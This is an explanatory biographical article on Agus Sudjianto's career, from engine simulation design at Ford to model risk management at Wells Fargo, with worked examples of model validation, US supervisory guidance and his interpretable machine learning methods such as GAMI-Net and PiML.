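# Agus Sudjianto: from engine design and engineering statistics to head of model risk at Wells Fargo

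## Who is Agus Sudjianto, and what does a head of model risk do?

Agus Sudjianto is an engineer who led model risk management at Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, until spring 2024. Bankers use the word "model" for a quantitative method that turns data into an estimate used for a decision, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Model risk is the possibility of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used, and a head of model risk runs the people, tests and rules by which a bank controls it. Sudjianto came to the work late, after more than a decade in the car industry. His posts, dated as closely as the public sources allow, are:

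- **Ford Motor Company**, early 1990s to about the start of 2004: engine design, latterly as a product design manager in the Powertrain Division
- **Bank of America**, from late 2003 or early 2004: process improvement, then head of quantitative risk
- **Lloyds Banking Group**, United Kingdom, until 2012 or 2013: director of modelling and analytics
- **Wells Fargo**, 2012 or 2013 to spring 2024: executive vice president and head of model risk
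- **H2O.ai**, a software company, from 2024: senior vice president of risk and technology
- **University of North Carolina at Charlotte**, from July 2024: executive in residence at the School of Data Science

Sudjianto gave the dates for Ford and Bank of America himself in *Agus Sudjianto Discusses Democratizing AI, Interpretable Machine Learning, and Lessons from Crises*, a podcast interview recorded around late summer 2024 by GDS Link, a lending-software company. The figure of "over 11 years" at Wells Fargo comes from UNC Charlotte's announcement of his post there, *SDS Welcomes Agus Sudjianto as the New Executive in Residence*. Counting back from spring 2024 gives the Wells Fargo start date in the list, which is also the latest he could have left Lloyds. It is unclear when he joined Lloyds.

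His first degree was in physics. He then took a PhD in engineering at Wayne State University in Detroit and a master's in System Design and Management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to his UNC Charlotte faculty profile, *Agus Sudjianto*. Sudjianto describes the doctorate as one in machine learning, in which programs infer rules from data. Both descriptions could be true, because an engineering thesis can be about machine learning. The dissertation would show what he meant by the term, but none of his published biographies gives its title or year, and a web search does not find them. When he graduated in the mid-1990s, nobody was hiring machine learning engineers and the title "data scientist" did not exist, so he got what he calls "a real job", designing engines.

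The order of events is also unclear. He recalls joining Ford in the early 1990s, but he also says he settled for the engine job after graduating a few years later. He may have studied while working at Ford, whose headquarters are close to Detroit, or he may have been speaking loosely.

### How far to trust the biography

Nearly all of this comes from Sudjianto himself, his employers or organisations that hosted him, and none of it is independent biography. Wells Fargo's *Agus Sudjianto* (2018) is a short official biography with no dates for any post. Stanford HAI's *Agus Sudjianto*, from the university's institute for human-centred AI, matches it almost word for word, and whole sentences also appear in his faculty profile and the podcast's notes. The four pages therefore amount to one source, probably a text that he or the bank supplied.

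The biographical pages differ on some titles. At Lloyds he was "modeling and analytics director and chief model risk officer" according to Wells Fargo, "Director of Analytics and Modeling" in UNC Charlotte's announcement, and director of enterprise analytics in the GDS Link introduction. The committee he chaired at Wells Fargo is the Model Risk Committee in the bank's text and the Model Governance Committee in the university's. The bank may have renamed it after 2018, or someone may have misremembered. These differences matter little, except that "chief model risk officer" would mean his job in Britain was already equivalent to the one he held at Wells Fargo, and two of the five biographical pages leave that title out.

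One conflict over dates looks more serious. In the podcast transcript, Sudjianto says "when I came back to the US in 2015 and 16", which would cut his time at Wells Fargo from eleven years to eight or nine. But the transcript is rough, with sentence breaks in odd places, and his next words are about American banks starting to look seriously at machine learning. The dates most likely refer to the banks' new interest, not his return. He also says he had worked on making machine learning transparent for "the last eight years", which fits his having started on that subject around 2016, when he was already in the US. The university's figure is the better one to rely on.

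### What a wrong model costs

An invented example shows what the job is for. A bank rates loan applicants with a scorecard, a formula that awards points for things like income, existing debt and missed payments, and converts the total into a probability of default. The bank makes 10,000 loans of $10,000 each, or $100 million in all. The predicted probabilities of default within the year average 2%, but 5% of the borrowers default. The bank loses 60% of the balance on each defaulted loan. After funding and running costs, but before default losses, the loans earn the bank 2% of the amount lent.

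| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 200 | 500 |
| Credit loss, at $6,000 per default | $1.2 million | $3.0 million |
| Earnings before credit losses | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Result for the year | $0.8 million profit | $1.0 million loss |

The bank has lost $1.8 million more than it planned for, and a business that looked sound is losing money. With an accurate forecast, the bank could have charged more, turned down the riskiest applicants or set aside more capital. This would not have saved the full $1.8 million, since some of those borrowers would have defaulted anyway. Once the losses arrive, it is too late to take these steps. As Sudjianto stresses in the GDS Link interview, a lender that has approved a loan still holds it when the next recession comes.

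The same 5% can arise in two ways. The scorecard may have been wrong from the start, because a programmer miscoded a variable or the data came only from years when few people lost their jobs. Or it may have been a good scorecard for the bank's existing customers, but a manager began using it on strangers who applied through a website, which checking the arithmetic would never reveal.

A scorecard can also rank applicants correctly but misstate their risk. If it understated everyone's risk by a factor of two and a half, it would still order them from safest to riskiest, and it would pass a test of ranking alone. The bank would turn away the right people but charge the rest too little.

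In model validation, people independent of a model's builders test it to find such faults, preferably before the bank uses it to make any loans.

### The 2011 guidance

Throughout Sudjianto's time at Wells Fargo, the reference text for this work in the United States was guidance that the Federal Reserve, the central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued together on 4 April 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the covering letter for the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The OCC sent the same text to its banks as Bulletin 2011-12. An earlier OCC bulletin, from 2000, had covered only validation. The OCC's *Sound Practices for Model Risk Management* (2011) explains that the new guidance also covers how banks build, use and govern models.

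The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn data into numerical estimates. It traces model risk to the two causes in the example, fundamental errors and misuse. Sudjianto's own phrase for model risk, "when model wrong or wrongly used", is similar.

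The agencies describe three core elements of validation. The first is *conceptual soundness*, which means that the model's design makes sense and the evidence supports it. For the scorecard, a validator would ask why the developers chose these variables and whether the past borrowers in the data resemble current applicants. This element also includes sensitivity analysis, in which the validator changes an input slightly, such as income by a few dollars, and checks how much the score changes. A large jump suggests that the model is unstable.

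*Ongoing monitoring* begins when the bank starts using the model. Staff check that its input data are still accurate and that nobody has changed the code without approval, and they compare its estimates with a benchmark such as a credit bureau's data. They also track overrides, the cases in which a loan officer rejects the model's result. If officers override the model often, or their decisions are consistently better than its results when they do, the agencies regard that as a sign that the model needs rebuilding.

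*Outcomes analysis* compares forecasts with what happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, which uses a period that the developers did not draw on when they built the model. The comparison needs a range, because no forecast is exact. If borrowers defaulted independently of one another, a true rate of 2% on 10,000 loans would produce 200 defaults on average, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14, and the count would fall between 173 and 227 about 95% of the time. Five hundred is more than twenty standard deviations away. Real borrowers are not independent, since a recession can make many of them default at once, so a realistic range is much wider. The agencies therefore told banks to look for the cause of a miss, which might be a missing factor, a false assumption such as a straight-line relationship, or chance. Back-testing is also slow, because a five-year loan takes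 five years to finish, so for models with long horizons the agencies also wanted early-warning measures that started very shortly after launch.

All this depends on what the agencies call "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. They thought it took incentives, competence and influence. They noted that the people who use a model day to day seldom dispute a result that works to their advantage. A lending department with sales targets, for example, has little reason to complain that 2% looks low. Validators should therefore have no stake in the verdict, and the agencies suggested tying their pay to the quality of their reviews. Influence means that validators can take a finding past the developers to someone senior enough to act on it. If validators find significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should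 use it only under very tight constraints, until its developers have fixed them. If the deficiencies are too serious to fix, the bank should reject the model.

This part of the guidance helps explain why a bank would have a post like Sudjianto's. The agencies did not prescribe a head of model risk, but a large bank with many models needs somebody senior enough to refuse one that a profitable business line wants. At Wells Fargo he reported to the chief risk officer, who reported to the chief executive and the board. The job also involves routine work, since the agencies expected banks to keep an inventory of their models and to review each one at least once a year.

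### The revision of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, two years after Sudjianto left Wells Fargo, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and the three elements of validation but loosens much of the rest. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It replaces the fixed yearly review with a schedule that depends on the model. The agencies now write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure", although reviewers still need enough independence to stay objective. Supervisors will not criticise a bank for non-compliance alone, but they may still act if poor control of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

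The definitions are also narrower. A model is now a "complex" quantitative method, and the term no longer covers simple spreadsheet arithmetic or fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. In 2011 the agencies had warned that spreadsheets that staff build for themselves were particularly prone to model risk. Model risk now covers only adverse financial consequences, whereas the older definition also included damage to a bank's reputation.

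Two passages in the revised guidance are especially relevant to Sudjianto's interests. In the first, the agencies accept that a validator may learn more about the conceptual soundness of some models from "interpretability measures", or from benchmarking against other models, than from evaluating the theory. This suits machine learning, where there is often little theory to evaluate, and is close to the subject of his research. In the second, a footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions on a user's behalf, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore still covers a machine learning scorecard but not a chatbot that answers customers' questions about their loans. The agencies left banks to choose suitable controls for such tools. In its bulletin on the revision, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the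 OCC added that the three agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

The OCC has since partly filled the gap. On 4 November 2026 it announced a framework for its examiners in a bulletin entitled *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence, and the OCC (2026) took the term from an executive order. The framework deals mainly with generative and agentic systems, and examiners are to judge them more by what could go wrong than by how sophisticated they are. For example, the OCC says that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Under the April definition, an agent built purely on fixed rules would probably not count as a model. The framework sets no supervisory expectations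 for the banks themselves, as the law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

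## How did he get from engines at Ford to risk models at Bank of America and Lloyds?

Sudjianto joined Ford during what he calls the quality movement in American car manufacturing. He worked on quality and reliability engineering, then moved into engine design. He told GDS Link that he spent much of his time at Ford on V6 and V8 engines, the last of them a 3.5-litre V6, but he does not say which parts he worked on. UNC Charlotte describes his Ford posts as managerial roles in product development, computer-aided engineering and quality improvement.

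He also says he was one of Ford's first Six Sigma master black belts, though his own account is the only source for this. Six Sigma is a method of quality management that uses data to reduce variation in a process and remove defects. The name refers to an ideal process whose acceptable limits lie six standard deviations, or sigmas, from the average, so almost nothing falls outside them. Ford describes green belts as entry-level practitioners, black belts as advanced and master black belts as experts who advise. The rank of master black belt was not rare by the time he left. In June 2003 Ford had more than 200 master black belts and 2,200 black belts, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest.

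### Why engineers experiment on a simulation

One problem in his published engine work is piston slap, the knock of a piston against its cylinder wall. Engineers can estimate the noise with a simulation before anyone builds the engine, but the program has to calculate the forces and movements over many tiny time steps. In 2005 Sudjianto and the statistician Runze Li published an analysis of one such simulation. It had six inputs, including the length and shape of the piston's skirt (its lower side wall) and the position of the pin that holds the piston. Each run took 24 hours, according to *Revisiting Penalized Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Processes* (Mutoh, Booth and Stallrich, 2025), which returns to the same data.

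Trying five values of each of the six inputs in every combination would take 5⁶ = 15,625 runs, or nearly 43 years on one computer. Li and Sudjianto used 12 runs to build a surrogate model, a fast statistical approximation of the simulation, and tested it on 100 other runs. A planned set of runs like this is called a computer experiment. Its success depends on the choice of runs and the method for estimating results between them, and Sudjianto published on both.

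### Choosing the runs

Engineers testing physical engines repeat their measurements because the results vary. A simulation with no random element always gives the same output for the same inputs, so repeating a run wastes a day. Two runs that differ only in an unimportant input are almost as wasteful, and the engineer seldom knows in advance which inputs are unimportant. A Latin hypercube design avoids this problem by giving every input a different value in every run. In a plan of n runs, each input takes each of n levels exactly once.

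The rule does not guarantee good coverage, however. JMP's *Maximum Entropy Designs* (2021), a help page for statistical software, shows a 16-run Latin hypercube with bare patches. The problem is visible even with four runs and two inputs:

| Plan | Runs (first input, second input) | Smallest distance between two runs | Farthest that any corner lies from a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | (1,1), (2,2), (3,3), (4,4) | √2 ≈ 1.41 | √5 ≈ 2.24 |
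| Spread out | (1,2), (2,4), (3,1), (4,3) | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 1 |

Both plans obey the Latin rule. But in the diagonal plan the two inputs always rise together, so if the noise goes up the engineer cannot tell which input is responsible. The diagonal plan also leaves two corners of the square far from any run. The second plan is better on both counts, and also under the maximin criterion, which favours the plan whose closest pair of runs is farthest apart. The textbook chapter *Space-filling Design* lists Latin hypercubes and maximin distance among the most popular ways to spread out runs, and covers combinations of the two.

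Four runs and two inputs allow only 24 Latin plans. Two of them have a minimum distance of √5 between runs, and the other 22 have a minimum of √2. A person can check 24 plans by hand, but 12 runs and six inputs allow about 2.5 × 10⁴³, far too many for a computer to list.

*An efficient algorithm for constructing optimal design of computer experiments* (Jin, Chen and Sudjianto, 2005) offered a way to search these plans. Each step in such a search usually swaps two values of one input, which keeps the plan Latin. Getting from the diagonal plan to the better one takes three swaps, and the smallest distance stays at √2 after the first two. A search that accepted only improvements would therefore never leave the diagonal plan. The paper's "enhanced stochastic evolutionary" algorithm avoids this by sometimes accepting a swap that does not help.

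Of his engineering papers, this is the one that others have clearly used. Husslage, Rennen and colleagues (2011) used the algorithm to help build a database of Latin hypercubes, so that other people would not have to search for their own. The simulation software company COMSOL cites the paper in the documentation of its tools for measuring uncertainty.

### Filling in the gaps

Once the runs are finished, the statistician needs a formula that predicts the output at settings nobody has tried. Li and Sudjianto used a Gaussian process, which engineers also call kriging:

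Y(x) = μ + Z(x)

Here x is a list of input settings, Y(x) is the simulation's output at those settings, μ is the average output, and Z(x) is the amount by which the output at x departs from the average. Nobody knows Z(x) at an untried setting, so the statistician treats it as random, with a mean of zero and a variance of σ², and assumes that similar settings have similar departures. The correlation between the departures at two settings x and x′ is

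exp(−Σ θₖ(xₖ − x′ₖ)²)

The sum runs over the inputs, where xₖ and x′ₖ are the two values of input k. The nonnegative parameter θₖ controls how quickly the correlation fades as those values move apart. Changing input k makes little difference if θₖ is close to zero, but the output can change a lot over a short distance if θₖ is large.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is one input with θ = 1, the average noise is 60 decibels, and a single run at x = 0 gave 64. At x = 0 the prediction is exactly 64, with no uncertainty. At x = 0.5 the correlation with that run is e^(−0.25) = 0.78, so the prediction is 60 + 0.78 × 4 = 63.1 decibels, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.78²) σ = 0.63σ. At x = 2 the correlation is 0.02, so the prediction falls back to 60.1 and the uncertainty is almost as large as if there had been no run. The same principle applies with more runs, but the arithmetic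 also has to allow for the correlations among them.

The difficult part is finding the θs. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed outputs most probable. After subtracting the average from the outputs, the statistician maximises

log L = −(n/2) log σ² − ½ log|R| − yᵀR⁻¹y / (2σ²)

plus a constant that does not matter. In this formula n is the number of runs, y is the list of outputs, R is the matrix of correlations between every pair of runs, and |R| is its determinant. There is a direct formula for the best σ² but none for the best θs, so a computer has to search for them.

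With very few runs, the search can fail. Li and Sudjianto's example was a sine curve sampled at six evenly spaced points between 0 and 10. When Mutoh and colleagues repeated it, the likelihood was almost flat for large values of θ, so no value was clearly best. If the search returns a very large value, the model treats the runs as unrelated, and its predictions between the points move back towards the average.

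Li and Sudjianto proposed penalising large values of θₖ. Instead of log L, the statistician maximises log L − n Σ p(θₖ), where the penalty p grows with θₖ and a number λ sets how severe it is. They recommended choosing λ by cross-validation. The statistician leaves out one run (or a group of runs), predicts it from the rest, repeats this until every run has been left out, and keeps the λ that gives the smallest errors.

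The later evidence for this method is mixed. Mutoh and colleagues found that a small penalty did correct the poor fit to the sine curve, but choosing λ by leaving out one run at a time, as the 2005 paper had recommended, led to no penalty. On the piston data, with the original 12 runs for fitting and 100 for testing, the typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.767 with ordinary maximum likelihood and 0.768 with the penalty. Their analysis differed from the 2005 one because they replaced its method of inverting the matrix R, which had given a very poor fit on the sine curve.

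They conclude that the idea has merit but that neither researchers nor practitioners have taken it up. They propose a different measure for choosing λ and have released it, along with the 2005 method, in *Penalized Likelihood in Gaussian Processes* (CRAN, 2026), a free package for the statistical language R. Even with the new measure, the gains over maximum likelihood were modest in their tests, and a stronger penalty made the predictions slightly worse on one of the four test functions.

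Some simulations produce a whole curve, such as the force at every moment of an engine's cycle, instead of a single number. In *Modeling Computer Experiments with Functional Response*, Li, Sudjianto and Zhang (2005) extended kriging to this case by replacing the constant average μ with a smooth function. They applied the method to designing a valvetrain, the mechanism that opens and closes an engine's valves. The following year Sudjianto, Li and the statistician Kai-Tai Fang published a book, *Design and Modeling for Computer Experiments*, on choosing runs and fitting surrogates.

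By the time these papers and the book appeared, Sudjianto was working for a bank. At least some of the work must date from his Ford years, since the piston data first appeared in a 2003 paper.

### "I know nothing about banking"

Bank of America recruited him for his knowledge of processes. He says in the GDS Link interview that the bank wanted to grow by improving its operations and had taken up Six Sigma. He warned the people hiring him that he knew nothing about banking, and they said they would surround him with people who did. He describes the first six to eight months as one of the hardest periods of his career. At Ford he had known his subject and people listened to him, but at the bank he was a senior executive who had to learn the business from those around him.

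It is unclear when or why he moved from process improvement to head of quantitative risk. The move may have been a small change, because his first job at the bank was already in its risk management organisation. As head, he managed quantitative risk groups and developed methods for them, according to UNC Charlotte.

A paper on money laundering gives a better idea of how his old skills carried over. Banks must report customers who seem to be hiding where criminal money came from, and an investigator can easily spend 10 hours deciding whether one account is suspicious. For a statistician this resembles the engine problem, with investigations in place of slow simulations. *Active Learning Through Sequential Design, With Applications to Detection of Money Laundering* (2009), which Sudjianto wrote with Deng, Joseph and one other colleague, is about which accounts a bank should investigate first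 to learn the most.

They scored each account on two features. The first, x₁, measured how far the customer's behaviour differed from their own past behaviour and from that of similar customers. The second, x₂, measured how much money flowed through the account and how fast. They combined these into a score, z = wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂, where w is the weight on the first feature, and assumed that the probability that an account is suspicious rises with z along an S-shaped curve. They wanted to find the line on which that probability equals 75%. Accounts above the line would get a full investigation.

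The procedure starts with a rough guess at the line. The computer finds the 15 accounts closest to the line and picks the one whose result should most improve the estimates of the unknown quantities. An investigator examines that account, the computer redraws the line, and the process repeats. Always picking the closest account would bunch the investigations together and leave the weight w poorly estimated.

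Deng and colleagues tried this on 92 personal accounts from an unnamed financial institution. After 20 investigations, the line was very close to the one they got from investigating all 92. At 10 hours each, the other 72 would have taken about 720 hours. The line also improved faster with this method than with picking accounts at random or spreading them out by the maximin criterion. Spreading out makes sense for an engine, where the designer wants to know the whole surface, but here only the area around the line matters.

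The test was small, and all the accounts came from one group of similar customers. It used the investigators' verdicts as the truth, so it cannot show how many launderers the investigators missed.

Sudjianto and five co-authors surveyed the wider problem in a 2010 article for the statistics journal *Technometrics*, covering both traditional statistics and machine learning, with fraud and money laundering as the main examples. The journal's editor, Steinberg (2010), summarises the difficulties they describe in *Special Issue Features Anomaly Detection*. Financial crimes affect millions of people a year but are rare among the enormous number of transactions. As a hypothetical example, if 100 of 100,000 accounts were used to launder money, and a test caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, the bank would get 90 true alerts and 999 false ones. Criminals also try to look like ordinary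 customers and change their methods quickly, so a pattern that worked last year may be useless now. Because of legal limits and slow investigations, the bank may not find out in time whether a suspicion was right, which leaves the statistician with few reliable examples to learn from.

### Lloyds and the crises

Sudjianto probably joined Lloyds in 2009 or soon after. The 2009 paper still lists him as a senior vice president at Bank of America, and he recalls going to Europe after the 2008 financial crisis, in time for the euro crisis. There is little public information about his work at Lloyds. UNC Charlotte says he led both the development and the oversight of risk models across the whole group. If so, he was in charge of both the people who built the models and those who checked them. That arrangement would need some care, since the American agencies insist on objective reviewers, but none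 of the biographies explains how Lloyds kept the two roles apart.

He says more about what the crises taught him. He told GDS Link that models work in good times, when a bank hardly needs them, and fail in bad times, when it badly needs to predict its losses. He calls each crisis "humbling". He does not name a model that failed at either bank or say how large its errors were, so this is a practitioner's general lesson, not a measured result. Models may also seem to work better in good times than they do, because errors then cost a bank little and can go unnoticed.

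Still, there is good reason to expect the pattern, because a bank fits its models to past data and a crisis is by definition unlike most of the past. His clearest example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when unemployment shot up and output fell in a way that the models' data had never included. An engine designer worried about an extreme setting can run the simulation at that setting, whereas a bank has to wait for a recession to see how borrowers behave in one.

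Sudjianto advises banks to assume that a model will be wrong and to decide beforehand what they will do when it is. For forecasts of losses in a future crisis, where past data are a poor guide, he also recommends running a second model built in a different way, because "different model will be wrong differently".

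## What did he do at Wells Fargo?

As head of corporate model risk, Sudjianto ran the group that checked Wells Fargo's models. He also chaired the bank's model risk committee and reported to its chief risk officer. By 2022 he was also a member of the bank's management committee, according to *Responsible AI in Finance* (2022), Claremont McKenna College's notice for a talk he was due to give there. He kept writing code and publishing papers while he held the job. Most of that technical work supported his argument that lenders should use models whose calculations people can read directly.

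### Running model risk

He was responsible for model risk across the whole bank, which had $1.97 trillion in assets in August 2020. That month Wells Fargo named leaders for the new risk structure it had announced in May. The structure had five chief risk officers for lines of business, but a leader still oversaw model risk across the company. None of his biographies gives the number of his staff or of the models they checked.

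Under the 2011 guidance, a group like his could approve a model, restrict its use or refuse it. Banks seldom publish such decisions, and in the GDS Link interview he names no model that his group refused. The best evidence of how the group worked is his slides from March 2017, *Quantitative risk management and stress test to ensure safety and soundness* (Sudjianto, 2017), which explain how to validate the models behind the annual stress test. In that test, a large bank projects its losses, income and capital over nine quarters of a hypothetical recession.

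Validators were to rerun the model, or recode it themselves, to confirm its results. They would also remove the stressed period from the data, re-estimate the model and see how it performed. Then they would build rival models, which he expected to be more complicated than the official model and probably more accurate, because nobody had to maintain them or run them to a deadline.

He also argued that a stress-test model's sensitivity to the economy matters more than its fit to past data. If a model of defaults includes both the unemployment rate and a marker for 2009, when unemployment was high, the marker can account for much of the effect of unemployment. The model would then fit 2009 well, but its predicted defaults would barely rise in a new recession.

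If a bank has to use a model despite its weaknesses, it can add an overlay, which is an adjustment to the model's result. For example, if losses in the last downturn were a fifth higher than the model had forecast, the bank might raise a new forecast from $500 million to $600 million. In his slides, Sudjianto allows for overlays based on management's judgement as well as on calculation.

Wells Fargo was in serious trouble with its regulators for much of this time. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred it from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and controls. The cap stayed in place until June 2025, more than a year after Sudjianto left. The bank had long prized the autonomy of its business units, according to *Wells Fargo Builds Out a Team of CROs*, an article from GARP, a professional body for risk managers. In January 2020 the OCC imposed a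 $17.5 million penalty on the bank's former chairman and chief executive, John Stumpf. One failure involved a calculation of the kind validators check. In its quarterly reports for 2018, Wells Fargo disclosed an error in a tool for deciding which struggling borrowers qualified for easier mortgage terms. By its later count, the bank had wrongly denied or failed to offer new terms to about 870 customers, about 545 of whom lost their homes to foreclosure. The error dated from 2010, before Sudjianto joined, and the bank did not say whether his group had ever reviewed the tool.

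### The case against explaining a model afterwards

An American lender that turns down an applicant must give the principal reasons. If the lender used a credit scoring system, the reasons must relate only to factors the system actually scored, and they must include every factor that was a principal reason. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2022 that this duty applied in full to decisions by complex algorithms, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026).

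The task is fairly easy with a traditional scorecard, because anyone can see how many points the applicant lost on each factor. A machine learning model may combine hundreds of inputs in ways that nobody can follow. Many lenders therefore use a second program after training to produce an approximate account of the model's output, called a post-hoc explanation. One popular program, LIME, feeds the model slightly altered copies of an applicant's data and fits a simple formula to the results. Another, SHAP, divides a prediction among the inputs by averaging how much each input changes the prediction when added to different combinations of the others.

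Sudjianto objects that these are approximations, and that a lender should not base a decision about somebody's loan on an approximate reason. He told GDS Link that such explainers "are not reliable". He favors inherently interpretable models, which developers design from the start so that people can read the exact calculation. He and Scott Zoldi made the case for such models in lending on *Agus Sudjianto/Scott Zoldi*, a podcast from the research non-profit FinRegLab.

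He had been less absolute earlier. In IIF's *FRT Episode 103* (2021), a podcast from a financial industry trade association, he described how post-hoc and built-in explanations suit different kinds of applications.

### Reading a neural network exactly

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of small units. In a ReLU network, each unit calculates a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, or zero if it is not. A network with one input and two such units might be:

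f(x) = 2 max(0, x − 1) − 3 max(0, x − 3)

The first unit switches on when x passes 1, and the second when x passes 3. Between those points the network is a straight line:

| Input | First unit | Second unit | f(x) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | off | off | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1 and 3 | on | off | 2x − 2 | 2 |
| Above 3 | on | on | 7 − x | −1 |

These three lines match the network's output at every x. A post-hoc method can miss them. At x = 2.8 the true slope is 2, but a line fitted to the network's outputs at 1.8, 2.8 and 3.8 has a slope of 0.8, because the last point lies beyond the bend. Points closer together would give the right slope, but the analyst must choose the spacing without knowing where the bends are.

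Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, applied this principle to networks of any size. Each combination of units that are on and off defines a region of the input space, and within that region the network is a linear formula. For a network with two hidden layers, the coefficients of that formula are:

w₂D₂W₁D₁W₀

W₀, W₁ and w₂ hold the network's weights, from the first layer to the output. D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The small example has one hidden layer, so between 1 and 3 its slope is 2 × 1 × 1 − 3 × 0 × 1 = 2.

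They tested the method on mortgage data, altered for confidentiality, with 55 inputs. A network with two layers of five units split the borrowers into 62 regions. Fourteen of these had only one borrower or had borrowers who all had the same outcome, so the local formula meant little. They merged similar neighbouring regions until three were left and fitted a new formula to each.

The simpler model was slightly more accurate, with an AUC of 0.839 on new data against 0.832 for the network. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The merged formulas also made sense to a lender. In the riskiest group, for example, the most important input was whether the borrower was already behind on payments. But the merged model replaces the network, so its formulas do not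 explain the original network's decisions.

A second test, on 9,871 credit records from the scoring company FICO, revealed a bigger problem. A network with four layers of 40 units produced 7,423 local formulas from about 7,900 training records, nearly one per borrower. Each formula was exact, but there were too many for anyone to review. When Sudjianto and colleagues merged the regions where the formulas applied, only one region was left. They concluded that ordinary logistic regression, the standard method behind scorecards, was enough for these data.

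*Wells touts new explainability technique for AI credit models*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net, reported that a team at Wells Fargo had begun deploying a new way to explain ReLU networks for credit decisions.

### Building a model from readable parts

Another way to keep a neural network readable is to limit what it can learn. Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2020), in *GAMI-Net*, built a model from many small networks, each of which sees only one or two inputs:

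g(E[y]) = μ + Σ hⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, such as the probability of default, and g is a fixed function that converts it to a scale on which effects add up. μ is a constant baseline. Each hⱼ is the effect of one input, which a person can view as a curve, and each fⱼₖ is the joint effect of two inputs, which a person can view as a coloured map. In a lending model, a curve might show how risk changes with income, and a map might show how the effect of debt depends on income.

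The training procedure drops effects that contribute little. It also includes a pair of inputs only if at least one of them matters on its own, which leaves fewer pairs to search.

Yang and colleagues compared GAMI-Net with several other methods, including XGBoost, a popular program that adds up many small decision trees. On two of their datasets, the average results over ten repeats were:

| Model | Predicting which bank customers open a deposit account (AUC, higher is better) | Predicting bicycle hires per hour (typical error, lower is better) |
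|---|---|---|
| GAMI-Net | 0.933 | 53.7 |
| XGBoost | 0.930 | 42.3 |
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.906 | 159.1 |

On the bank data, the difference between GAMI-Net and XGBoost is too small to matter. On the bicycle data, GAMI-Net's error was 27% larger. One likely reason is that hires depend on several things at once, such as the hour, the weather and whether it is a working day, while GAMI-Net combines at most two. Neither dataset concerns loan defaults, so a lender would have to measure on its own data how much accuracy it loses by using the more readable model.

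### PiML and testing to failure

In December 2021 Sudjianto and four colleagues began turning this research into software for a conference workshop on validating machine learning. They released it for free on 4 May 2022 as PiML (Python Interpretable Machine Learning). He said in 2024 that people had downloaded it more than 300,000 times, though the number of users was probably much smaller, since download counts can include repeat and automated installations.

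Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PiML Toolbox for Interpretable Machine Learning Model Development and Diagnostics*, list nine kinds of interpretable model in the toolbox, including GAMI-Net and ReLU networks. Despite his criticism of post-hoc explanation, PiML also includes LIME and SHAP, which work on any model. It has tests for accuracy and for fairness between groups, and four others that look for ways a model could fail:

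- **Weak spots.** The program divides the data by one or two inputs and looks for regions with large errors. A model might be accurate on average but poor for young borrowers with high debts. A search through hundreds of regions will also turn up some that look bad by chance, so a validator should check any weak spot on fresh data.
- **Reliability.** This test measures how uncertain the predictions are. Suppose a model estimates house prices, and a validator checks it on 99 sales that it has not seen. If the 90th smallest error is $30,000, a range of $30,000 either side of each new estimate should contain the true price about 90% of the time, provided that the new houses are like the old ones.
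- **Robustness.** The validator adds random errors to the inputs, for example by moving each income up or down by a few per cent, and watches how quickly accuracy falls as the errors grow.
- **Resilience.** This test deals with distribution shift, a change between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use. Suppose a model classifies 95% of ordinary borrowers correctly but only 80% of heavily indebted ones. If the heavily indebted make up 10% of applicants, its overall accuracy is 93.5%. If their share rises to 40%, accuracy drops to 89%, although the model has not changed.

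Sudjianto told GDS Link that the tests draw heavily on his years at Ford. An engine has to start in winter in Bemidji, Minnesota, and keep running in the heat of Death Valley, so engineers test it in both places. He thinks of a model as a product too, and says validators should "test it to failure", find the cause, and then fix the fault or manage the risk.

The comparison works well for robustness, since a validator can add as much noise as they like. It is weaker for resilience, because a bank cannot create a recession to test a model. The example above assumes that heavily indebted people will behave as they did before, but in a recession they may default far more often.

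### Is interpretability "solved"?

Sudjianto told GDS Link that he considers interpretability "solved" for tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns, such as a bank's loan records. He does not extend the claim to models of language or images. He argues that a lender can now have a machine learning model as easy to explain as a traditional one, so it has no excuse for using an opaque one.

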